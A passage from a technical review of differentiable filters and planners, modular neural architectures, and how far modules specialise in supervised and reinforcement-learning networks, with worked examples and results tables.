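Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2017), in *QMDP-Net*, specified how their network calculates its estimate as well as what it outputs. The network contains a Bayesian filter, which updates a belief about a robot's position, and a planner, which uses the belief to choose a move. Every operation in both is differentiable, so the error in the final action can be used to train the whole network.

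In the simplest task, a robot has a map of a grid-shaped building but doesn't know its position. It observes only whether each neighbouring square is blocked. In the noisy version, a move fails with probability 0.2, and each of the four readings is wrong with probability 0.1. The belief is an array with one number per square, and the filter updates it with the prediction and correction steps of Bayes' rule.

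The prediction is a convolution, which applies the same small table of transition probabilities, T, around every square. Suppose the belief is 0.50 in square 1 of a corridor and 0.50 in square 3, and the robot tries to move one square east. Four-fifths of each probability moves and one-fifth stays, so squares 1 to 4 now have 0.10, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.40. The correction multiplies each number by Z, the probability of the latest observation in that square. If the robot detects a wall to the north and only square 2 has one, Z is 0.9 there and 0.1 elsewhere. Dividing by the total then gives a belief of 0.02, 0.86, 0.02 and 0.10.

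The filter has to learn T and Z during training, and a small network computes Z from the map. The filter's numbers always add up to 1, but they are correct only if T and Z are. Even a well-trained filter is approximate in this task, because a convolution applies the same weights at every square, whereas the result of a real move depends on whether a wall is in the way.

The planner first calculates Q(s, a) for each square as if the robot could see its position. It then averages these values using the belief:

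q(a) = Σₛ Q(s, a) b(s)

This method, QMDP, is fast because it assumes that the agent will know its state after the next action. It therefore assigns no value to gathering information. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in either of two positions. Turning left is worth 10 in the first and 6 in the second, turning right is worth 6 and 10, and staying put is worth 9 in both because QMDP assumes the robot will know its position on the next step. The averages are 8, 8 and 9, so the robot stays put, learns nothing, and makes the same choice again.

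### Beating the algorithm inside the network

Karkus and colleagues trained the network to imitate an expert's actions, so their experiments are not reinforcement learning. The expert was QMDP itself, using the true model of each environment. The network received the starting belief but no true positions or later beliefs. The table gives success rates in test environments.

| Task | QMDP with true model | QMDP-net | QMDP-net with an LSTM as its filter | Convolutional network with an LSTM |
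|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 30 × 30 grids | 97.6% | 98.6% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| New 29 × 29 mazes | 63.2% | 98.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% |
| Hallway2 | 37.3% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% |
| One fixed grid | 98.8% | 98.6% | 97.0% | 98.4% |

In the large grids and mazes, the built-in filter worked far better than an LSTM in its place. It made almost no difference in Hallway2, a standard test designed to expose QMDP's short-sightedness, or when the building never changed.

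The network's success in the mazes seems surprising, since it runs the same algorithm as the expert and learns its model from the expert's behaviour. Part of the explanation is that Karkus and colleagues trained it only on the expert's successful demonstrations, so it never had to imitate a robot that was stuck. When they included unsuccessful demonstrations, the network no longer did better than QMDP.

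The rest of the explanation is that the true model is not the best one for an approximate planner. Karkus and colleagues showed this by altering the rewards in ordinary QMDP by hand and judging the results on the original task. They multiplied the penalty for staying put by 50 and the penalty for turning right by 10. In the example above, if each action originally had a penalty of 0.1, these changes would lower the value of staying from 9 to about 4.1 and the value of turning right from 8 to about 7.1. The robot would then turn left and see something new.

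In the 29 × 29 mazes, this change raised QMDP's success from 63.2% to 93.0%, closing about 86% of the gap between QMDP and the trained network. The filter still used the true model, so most of the improvement is possible without distorting the belief. In the one example that Karkus and colleagues show, the trained filter's beliefs stayed fairly close to the correct ones, but they don't report how large the errors were across many trials. The filter and planner also had separate transition weights, so the planner could use a false model of movement without the filter using it too.

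### When training distorts the filter

A filter can drift, however, if changing its belief is the easiest way to improve the action. *Differentiable Algorithm Networks for Composable Robot Learning* (Karkus, Ma and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a robot that starts in square A and has to move right to square B, then down. Moving down from A takes it into a puddle. Each move fails with probability 0.4, and the robot receives no observations. The best plan is to move right several times, until the robot has almost certainly reached B, and then move down.

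The robot's planner considers only the most likely square. With the correct model, the most likely square after one move is B, so the robot goes down even though there is still a 40% chance that it is in A. End-to-end training solved the problem by raising the filter's failure probability above 0.5. The table shows the chance that the robot is still in A for the true failure probability and two possible learned ones.

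| Moves right | True chance | Filter with 0.55 | Filter with 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

With a learned value of 0.55, the robot moves right twice before going down, and with 0.75 it moves right three times. The error in its belief improves its behaviour, so an engineer who corrected the belief would send the robot into the puddle more often, and might conclude that the planner had developed a fault.

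The same study included a larger navigation task on 19 × 19 maps. The filter and planner reached the goal in 63.8% of trials when each was trained separately to match the true environment, and in 99.6% when they were trained jointly. The jointly trained planner had learned a large penalty for staying put, much like the rewards altered by hand in the QMDP-net study. Karkus and colleagues state that nothing enforced the meaning of the filter's output in the joint version, and that the gain in performance made the models less reusable. They didn't measure how far the belief had moved from the correct one, though this would have been simple because the filter gives a probability for every position and the simulator records the true position.

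Parts of a filter can become inaccurate even without a planner. Jonschkowski, Rastogi and Brock (2018), in *Differentiable Particle Filters*, trained a particle filter, like the one for Mountain Hike, solely to estimate a robot's position. When the researchers trained the filter's model of the robot's motion separately, it learned the true amount of noise. End-to-end training made it overestimate the noise, yet the filter located the robot more accurately. Overestimating the noise probably helps because it spreads the particles more widely, which lets the filter recover from errors elsewhere in the system.

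Jonschkowski and colleagues trained the filter to give a high probability to the robot's true position, so the final belief had to stay informative even though one of the models behind it became inaccurate. The puddle robot's training objective depended only on its actions, so it placed no such requirement on the belief.

The built-in structure also kept the filter from learning a misleading shortcut. An LSTM trained on the same data learned to estimate the robot's position partly from its actions, because the robot tended to behave differently in different places. When the robot switched to a different exploration behaviour, the LSTM's error rate rose above 80%, while the particle filter's was 5% or 26%, depending on which exploration behaviour it had trained on.

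Shcherba and colleagues derived which errors an action-based objective tolerates. Let e be the error in the estimated state and J the matrix of rates at which the controller's action changes with each part of the state. For small errors, the action is wrong by about Je, so the loss is about

eᵀJᵀJe

Suppose the controller's command changes by 2 units per centimetre of error in a ball's estimated sideways position, but by only 0.1 units per centimetre of error in its estimated height. A sideways error of 1 cm then changes the command as much as a height error of 20 cm. The height estimate could become useless to a human reader without much effect on control.

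They began by training on the error in the state and gradually shifted all the weight to the error in the action. In a task where a robot arm balances balls on a tray, this raised success to 64%, from 29% with training on the state alone. But by the end of training nothing directly penalised an inaccurate state, so the improvement in control is not evidence that the state became more accurate. *Denoising Particle Filters* (2026) instead trains each part of a filter on single steps. Designers can then add a new sensor model without retraining the rest, and accuracy was similar to or better than with end-to-end training.

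### A module named after heading

Staples (2026), in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, divided an agent into modules based on functions that biologists attribute to parts of the insect brain. The agent searches a flat world for food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. At each step it observes ten numbers, including its heading, the direction and distance of the food and of the nearest obstacle, and the direction of the predator.

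One recurrent module of 32 units is meant to track heading. Its connections start in a ring, like the circuits thought to represent direction in insects. A "memory" module turns the current sensory signals into a pattern in which at most 32 of 512 units are active. A recurrent command centre combines the outputs of both modules with the sensory signals, and outputs the value estimate and instructions for four controllers named stabilise, avoid, approach and explore. An arbiter then weights each controller's proposed movement.

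The two centralised baselines were a feed-forward network and a GRU, each with a similar number of weights. Staples trained every design six times.

| Agent | Weights | Final return (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Insect-inspired | 476,063 | −2,799 ± 964 |
| Centralised GRU | 464,133 | −3,778 ± 628 |
| Centralised feed-forward | 438,021 | −4,728 ± 772 |

The modular agent did best on average but varied most between runs. Its lead over the GRU is about twice the standard error of the difference, which is suggestive for six runs of each. None of the agents had mastered the task. Each step close to the predator loses the agent between 26 and 31 points, so if the returns are plain sums of rewards, even the best average equals the penalty for about 90 to 108 such steps in an episode of at most 256.

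Staples reports no ablations, so we can't tell from the scores which module helped, or whether the advantage came from the separate controllers rather than the heading module. Staples also did not decode the heading state or intervene on it, so the paper doesn't establish that the module represents heading. Decoding alone would be weak evidence, because the agent already receives its heading as an input. That input also reaches the command centre without passing through the heading module, so the agent may not need the module. A better test would hide the heading input for a few steps and check whether the module kept track of the agent's turns, or rotate the activity around the ring and check whether the agent changed direction to match.

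The other modules' names also need testing. The memory module carries no activity of its own from one step to the next, so any record of recent events has to be in the recurrent modules. The arbiter's weights became as uneven as if one controller received about 99% of the weight at a typical step. But the training objective directly penalised even weights, and the same controller could have dominated throughout. Staples acknowledges that uneven weights don't guarantee that the arbiter switches between controllers appropriately.

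### The price of a readable output

Training the map-reading agent's position estimate requires the true position at every step. A simulator provides this, but a real robot needs another source. Brunner and colleagues suggest that a robot could train while it has a good GPS signal and rely on the localisation cell when the signal fails. Because the labels give only position, people can read only position from the cell's explicit output.

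QMDP-net doesn't need those labels, but its designer has to choose the set of possible states in advance and supply a starting belief. This is practical for a robot's position on a known map. If the robot also has to discover which squares contain furniture, the belief must cover every combination of position and furniture arrangement. For N squares there are N × 2ᴺ such states, which exceeds 10¹⁰⁰ on a 19 × 19 grid. In their 2019 study, Karkus and colleagues therefore left furniture out of the filter and trained an LSTM to steer the robot around it. The robot reached its goal in over 99% of trials, but only its belief about position had a prescribed meaning. Any information about obstacles in the LSTM would have to be decoded like any other hidden state.

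The insect-inspired design requires the least setup of the three because the designer only has to choose the division by hand, without providing position labels or a list of states. However, its heading state is 32 numbers with no prescribed units, so reading it would take the same decoders, controls and interventions as reading an undivided network.

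## Controlled experiments on separation and specialisation

Staples's modular agent differed from the undivided agents it was compared with in so many ways that the scores can't isolate the effect of any one division. Other researchers have used much simpler networks, in which they can change one feature of the division at a time and measure how far the modules specialise. Most of these networks use supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. They have no beliefs or rewards, but the experimenter knows exactly which jobs the task contains.

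### Two modules with an adjustable connection

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built a network from two recurrent modules, each of which receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network has to return one digit if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if not. This task suits a division of labour because each module can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, "odd" or "even".

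Every neuron in a module connects to every other neuron in it. Between the modules, the experimenters allow only a fraction p of the possible connections in each direction. They describe the resulting wiring with Q, a standard measure of how much denser the connections are within modules than chance would make them. For two equal modules,

Q = (1 − p) ÷ (2 × (1 + p))

Q is 0 if the modules are fully connected and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between them disappear. The table gives the number of connections in each direction for two module sizes.

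| p | Q | Connections, 25-neuron modules | Connections, 100-neuron modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 625 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | about 312 | 5,000 |
| 0.11 | 0.40 | about 69 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | about 6 | 100 |

### Measuring what each module does

Q describes only the wiring. To find out what the modules had learned, Béna and Goodman froze each trained network and scored how strongly each module was linked to each digit, in three ways:

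- *Probing*: they trained a new network to identify a digit from one module's activity. A module scores highly on a digit if the new network identifies it accurately.
- *Ablation*: they trained one readout to identify the digits from both modules together, then blanked out one module. A module scores highly on a digit if losing the module makes that digit much harder to identify.
- *Correlation*: they kept one digit fixed, varied the other, and checked how similar the module's activity stayed. A module scores highly on a digit if its activity changes little as long as that digit stays the same.

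They rescaled each score so that 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

For probing, the baseline is 0.1, the accuracy of random guessing among ten digits. A module's specialisation is its rescaled score on one digit minus its rescaled score on the other, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The network's specialisation is half the absolute difference between the two modules' specialisations.

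Suppose a probe on the left module identifies the left digit 91% of the time and the right digit 37% of the time. The rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.3, so the module's specialisation is 0.6. If the right module has the opposite specialisation, −0.6, the network scores 0.6. If probes on both modules identify both digits 91% of the time, the network scores 0. A network can therefore score low even when both modules have learned to represent both digits.

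*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an early version of the work, shows how easily a probe can mislead. A retrained readout could identify the digits very well even if the recurrent weights were random, just as Hennig and colleagues could decode beliefs from untrained reward predictors. Béna and Goodman therefore put a layer of only five neurons between each module and its readout, and retrained only the connections after that layer. Five neurons can carry the identity of a digit but little else about the picture.

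### Only very sparse connections produce specialists

With 25 neurons in each module, specialisation was still weak at values of Q above 0.4 and rose steeply only as Q approached its maximum. All three measures showed this pattern.

The 2021 experiments give more explicit thresholds, for modules of 100 neurons. The five-neuron probe and the correlation measure began to rise only when p fell below 0.01, or fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. The remaining measure was a count of how many of the network's weights in the top 5% for identifying one digit lay in each module. It began to rise at higher p, but rose little until p fell below about 0.11.

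The task requires each module to send only one bit, but the training objective doesn't penalise sending more. A hundred connections can carry far more than one bit, so each module tends to learn about both digits.

The navigation agents' modular critic has a much wider channel than this, with every possible connection present between its two modules. It separates them instead by withholding the current action from the recurrent module. In Béna and Goodman's terms, information about that action has a p of zero into the recurrent module. Zhang and colleagues' finding that confining value helps therefore doesn't conflict with the result that moderately sparse connections achieve little.

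### Inputs, resources and outputs

Béna and Goodman then varied the task and the architecture. Giving each module its own digit favoured specialisation. When both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most, and specialisation appeared once a module was too small to recognise both digits alone. When each module saw only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules mattered most. A narrow layer after the modules also increased specialisation.

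Specialisation required the two digits to vary separately. It disappeared when the experimenters made the digits match more often, because each digit then gave a module a lot of information about the other. Specialisation was stronger when the modules were given letters drawn from two separate sets, because learning to recognise one set helps less with recognising the other.

Belief and value resemble the matching digits more than the separate sets of letters. In the navigation task, an agent's estimate of its distance from the target largely determines the reward it can expect, so a module that has learned to estimate either one has most of what it needs to estimate the other.

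Specialisation also depended on how the network produced its answer. In one design, each module had its own output and the more confident module decided. In these networks, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied it with context. The deciding module had to know both digits, so the network received a low specialisation score. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is arguably a form of specialisation that their measures do not detect. Designers want the same arrangement from belief and value modules, with the belief module supplying context and the value module evaluating actions.

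### Specialisation that changes within a trial

A module's specialisation can also change from one time step to the next. When the digits stayed constant and the modules had many connections, specialisation collapsed as soon as they began to communicate, then stayed level. When the pictures were noisy and each step brought new evidence, specialisation kept falling, because further communication remained useful.

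In another version, the digits appeared at random times. While only the left digit was visible, both modules specialised on it. When the right digit appeared, the right module switched to its own digit, and specialisation then faded as the modules exchanged information.

In the navigation task, the agent first sees the target and then has to track its own movement without seeing the target. A module's role could also differ between these two periods, so a score averaged over the whole trial could hide specialisation that occurs in only one of them.

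### Modules that share many jobs, or none

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether modules would divide up a larger number of jobs. Each example contains some numbers and a label that indicates which rule to apply to them. If the numbers are 1 and 2, for instance, the answer is 3 under a rule of addition and 2 under a rule of multiplication. In the simplest version of the experiment, each rule is a different weighted sum:

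y = αx₁ + βx₂

where α and β depend on the rule. The recurrent version is closer to a belief update. It has a running state s, and the rule can change at every step:

new s = A × old s + B × new input

where A and B depend on the rule. A rule with A = 0.2 and B = 0.8 would trust new evidence, while one with A = 0.8 and B = 0.2 would mostly keep the old estimate. A third version used attention, in which each item in a sequence retrieves information from others.

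The researchers gave the network as many modules as there were rules, from 2 to 32, and compared four designs of similar size:

| Design | How it combines its modules |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | one undivided network |
| Modular | each module gives an answer and a confidence, and the confidences weight the answers |
| Modular-op | a separate function of the rule label alone sets the weights |
| GT-Modular | the designer assigns one module to each rule |

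"GT" stands for ground truth. Even in this design, the modules have to learn their rules from the data, because the designer only assigns a module to each rule.

Two things can go wrong when a network has to learn the assignment for itself. Collapse means that the network hardly uses some modules. Mittal and colleagues measure it in the least-used module as

collapse = 1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module)

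where R is the number of rules. Another collapse measure covers underuse across all the modules.

Poor specialisation means that modules do not correspond to rules. One measure of this is

1 − (mutual information between module and rule) ÷ log R

which is 0 if the rule determines the module and each module has one rule, and 1 if the choice of module has nothing to do with the rule. Another measure compares the table of which module handles which rule with the closest one-to-one assignment. The last one changes how often each rule appears and checks whether the use of the modules changes to match.

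A network can fail in either way without failing in the other, as four modules and four equally common rules show.

| Who does the work | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| All modules share every rule equally | 0 | 1 |
| Two modules have a rule each, one has two rules, one is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| One module handles every rule | 1 | 1 |

### The gap between learned and assigned roles

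Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks. The design with assigned roles performed best in most comparisons, and its networks learned faster. Modular networks trained end to end usually did better than undivided ones, but often only slightly. They suffered from collapse and poor specialisation, which both worsened as the number of rules grew. Choosing modules by the rule label alone helped a little.

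The modular networks had the capacity for a better solution, but training on the final answer alone did not produce it. Mittal and colleagues proved that, given enough units, a modular network can compute everything that the network with assigned roles can, and an undivided network can compute everything that either of them can.

The benefit of specialisation also depended on the number of rules. It was large when there were many, but with only a few, undivided networks often did about as well as divided ones, and sometimes better. A division into belief and value resembles the case with few rules, since it has only two jobs. The resemblance is loose, because only one rule applies at a time, whereas an agent has to update its belief and then compute values from it at every step.

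Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, report similar failures in the mixture of experts, a design in which a gate sets how much each module contributes to each answer. The original training method did not reliably divide the work sensibly between modules, even for simple pictures of digits and clothes. They improved specialisation with a different gate and an extra term in the training objective. Ye and colleagues' navigation agents had the same problem when attention collapsed onto one module.

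The modular navigation critic runs both of its modules at every step, in a fixed order. It has no gate, so it can't skip a module as a mixture of experts can. In this respect it resembles the design with assigned roles, but the assignment fixes only the modules' order and inputs, not how they divide the computation of value.

Recurrent networks don't automatically split their memory to match the parts of a task either. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks with two groups of units that had to remember two independent things at once. Both groups mixed the two unless training also reduced the mutual information between the groups. This method suits belief and value less well, because the value module needs the information in the belief, and a penalty on shared information would reduce how much of it reaches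 that module.

### What separate actors and critics keep

The separate actor and critic networks of Garcin and colleagues learned from reward and specialised without any instruction about what each should store. The actor's representation gained information about actions, and the critic's gained information about how one moment leads to the next.

The actor's and critic's representations also differed in how much information they contained about which level of the game the agent was playing. Compared with a shared representation, the actor's contained 20% less of this information and the critic's contained 35% more. A critic benefits from recognising a level, because the reward still available depends on what lies ahead in that level. But an actor that recognises its training levels can memorise what to do in each, and will then do badly in new ones.

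Garcin and colleagues proved a limit on this risk. The gap between the average return in training levels and in all levels is at most

√(2D² × I ÷ number of training levels)

where I is the actor's information about the level and D is the width of the range in which values can fall. With everything else equal, 20% less information lowers this limit by about 11%.

A separated agent outperformed a shared one with four times as many weights, so the extra weights that come with a second representation do not fully explain the advantage.

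### Why one representation may not suit both

Garcin and colleagues use an imaginary assembly line to argue that the most compact representations for the actor and the critic can be incompatible. Suppose that each correct decision earns a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and three parts remain. An agent that never makes mistakes will earn 3 whether or not the current part is defective, so the critic's most compact representation records only the number of parts remaining. An actor given only that number would do best to reject every part, because accepting a defective one ends the episode.

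The argument applies to critics that estimate the value of the situation as a whole. The navigation agents' critics estimate the value of a particular action, which requires more information. If a mistake earns nothing, rejecting a defective part is worth 3 and accepting it is worth 0, while accepting a good part is worth 3 and rejecting it is worth 2. A critic needs information about the part's condition to estimate these values. An actor and a critic of this kind therefore need more of the same information, and may specialise less when separated.

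*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes two risks when the actor and critic share a representation. If the critic's error dominates training, the representation may predict value well but be of little use to the actor. If the actor's objective dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and make training unstable.

### More information in, more information out

One of Garcin and colleagues' results seems to contradict specialisation. The separate actor's representation contained more information about value than the shared representation did, even though the actor was no longer trained to predict value.

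To explain this, they measured what share of the information in the agent's observations reached the actor's representation. For value, the share was about the same in the shared network (89%) and the separate actor (90%), but the observations contained more information about value when the networks were separate. The critic can affect the observations because its estimates help determine which actions the actor learns to repeat, and so which parts of the game the agent sees. For information about which level the agent was in, the share fell from 65% to 52%, so the separate actor had become more selective about it.

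The critic usually harmed performance through its influence on what the agent saw. An extra training task that arranged the critic's representation by differences in value usually increased the information about value in the observations, but the agents generally performed worse.

Comparisons of agents' memories also need to control for what each agent observed. If a decoder recovers more about value from one agent's memory than from another's, the first agent may have visited places where value was easier to infer from the observations. Feeding both agents the same recorded observations would remove this difference.

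These agents had no memory, so the study can't show how an actor's belief would differ from a critic's, but the T-Maze suggests the difference could be large.

### When separate neurons cost less

In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) offer some mathematical guidance on when a network should separate two variables. They analysed networks that use as little energy as possible and whose neurons, like those in the brain, cannot have negative activity. Each network has to store several variables so that each variable can be recovered exactly as a weighted sum of the network's activity.

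Two uncorrelated variables, x and y, each range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. If each variable has its own neuron, each neuron needs a constant of 1 added to keep its activity from going below zero, so the activities are x + 1 and y + 1. A mixed neuron would instead have activity x + y + b. The energy from variation in x and y is the same either way, so any difference in energy comes from the squares of the constants. For the separate neurons, these add up to 1² + 1² = 2.

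If every combination of x and y can occur, their sum can be as low as −2. The mixed neuron then needs b = 2, which adds a penalty of 4, and separation has the lower total penalty. If x and y are never extreme together, so that |x| + |y| never exceeds 1, the lowest sum is −1. The mixed neuron then needs only b = 1, and mixing has the lower total penalty.

Separation therefore depends much more on which combinations of values can occur than on whether the variables are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues confirmed this in networks that had to report two facts about an image. Removing the combinations in which both facts took extreme values made neurons mix the two, but removing combinations from the middle of the range did not, even though it made the facts more dependent on each other.

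Their experiment on position and reward is the closest to the case of belief and value. A recurrent network had to track its own position in a room and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward was in a random place, and in others it was in one of two fixed places. As long as some rooms had random rewards, different neurons encoded the two variables. When every room had fixed rewards, some combinations of position and displacement became impossible, and the same neurons encoded both.

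In an ordinary task, as in the rooms with fixed rewards, some combinations of belief and value never occur. A navigation agent that believes it is 20 steps from the target never expects the full reward of 10, so a long distance never occurs with a high value. The theory therefore suggests that an undivided network under these constraints would mix belief and value in the same neurons. If the reward were large in some trials and small in others, and the agent learned its size at the start of each trial, every combination of position and reward size could occur. The theory would then favour separate neurons for position and reward size, but not for position and value.

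This prediction may not apply to the agents in the earlier experiments. An LSTM's activity can be negative, so it doesn't need the added constants that make mixing use more energy. Without the constraints on activity and energy, the network in Dorrell and colleagues' image task did not separate the two facts.

The theory also implies that a specialised neuron can appear mixed if the experimenter overlooks the variable it encodes. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded the position of only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would conclude that the neurons for the third encoded a mixture of those two. Similarly, a neuron that tracked only elapsed time in a reinforcement-learning agent could appear to mix belief and value.

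### Noise, and dividing the network in advance

Noise inside the network can also favour separation. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a network with three hidden layers to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input, and added random noise to every neuron. The connections separated into four groups when the noise grew with the neuron's activity, as it does in real neurons, but the network mixed the four inputs when the noise had the same strength everywhere.

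The researchers derived the reason for a network with one hidden layer. On average, noise raises the squared error by an amount proportional to

Σ (outgoing weight)² × |activity|^α

where the sum runs over all the outgoing connections of the hidden neurons. With constant noise, α is 0, the activity drops out, and only the size of the weights matters. Mixing the inputs then costs nothing extra. With α of 1 or 2, the network reduces its error by keeping neurons quiet when they have strong outgoing connections, and a neuron that responds to only one input can be quiet more often. Adding this sum to the training objective produces the same separation without any noise.

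Stronger noise made the groups clearer but the answers less accurate. A linear network did not form separate groups even when the noise grew with activity, so the effect also depends on how the neurons respond.

Qian and colleagues report that, even with noise, the number of training examples needed for the groups to emerge grows exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task. For example, if covering the range of one input takes 10 examples, covering every combination of four inputs takes 10,000. A network that the designer has already divided into four can learn each function separately, and 10 well-chosen examples might be enough. Qian and colleagues also found that networks divided in advance performed better with noise and on inputs well outside their training data.

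This is a reason to build in a division even if an undivided network could eventually find it. It is consistent with the results for the navigation agents, where the division mainly reduced the training needed. But Qian and colleagues' four functions never interact, so the correct division for them is complete separation. A value module always depends on the belief module, so a division that kept it from getting the information it needs would do harm.

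### From toy tasks to agents with beliefs

The networks of Béna and Goodman, Mittal and colleagues, Dorrell and colleagues, and Qian and colleagues all learned small artificial tasks under supervision. Their negative results apply to agents better than their specific numbers do. The digit task and the rule tasks could be divided clearly between modules, yet training often failed to find that division. Separate wiring is therefore not enough to show that two modules in an agent have specialised. The threshold of p = 0.01 comes from two modules of 100 neurons that need to exchange a single bit. Béna and Goodman also acknowledge that their setting may be too simple for specialisation to emerge as it might in a larger system.

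Two features of reinforcement learning could help or hinder specialisation. The critic learns from its own earlier estimates, which are wrong at first, and the agent's actions determine what data it receives. Either module could adapt to the other's early errors and stay that way after those errors are gone.

The measures also need changing, because the modules in the digit task work side by side, whereas in the modular critic the recurrent module feeds the memoryless one. Suppose that rescaled decoding scores for position and value are 0.90 and 0.85 in the recurrent module, and 0.85 and 0.95 in the memoryless one. Béna and Goodman's formula gives a specialisation of 0.075, close to none. Yet a critic working as designed could produce these scores, because the recurrent module passes the position on, and the recurrent module's activity may already predict the value of the action the actor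 will take. Ablation has a similar problem, since blanking out the recurrent module would ruin both position and value.

A fairer test would measure how well each module predicts the values of actions that the actor would not take. If a decoder can read a range of these values from the recurrent module, that module is doing much of the value computation. If the decoder can read only the position, the memoryless module must be doing that computation.

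Researchers could also repeat the graded experiment on an agent by narrowing the channel between its modules. The modular critic's recurrent module passes on 128 numbers, whereas a navigation belief in the form of an extended Kalman filter consists of only 20 (five estimates and 15 distinct variances and covariances). But narrowing the channel would not guarantee that it carries a belief. As few as six numbers might describe the value of every joystick movement, so a channel too narrow for the full belief could still carry all the values.
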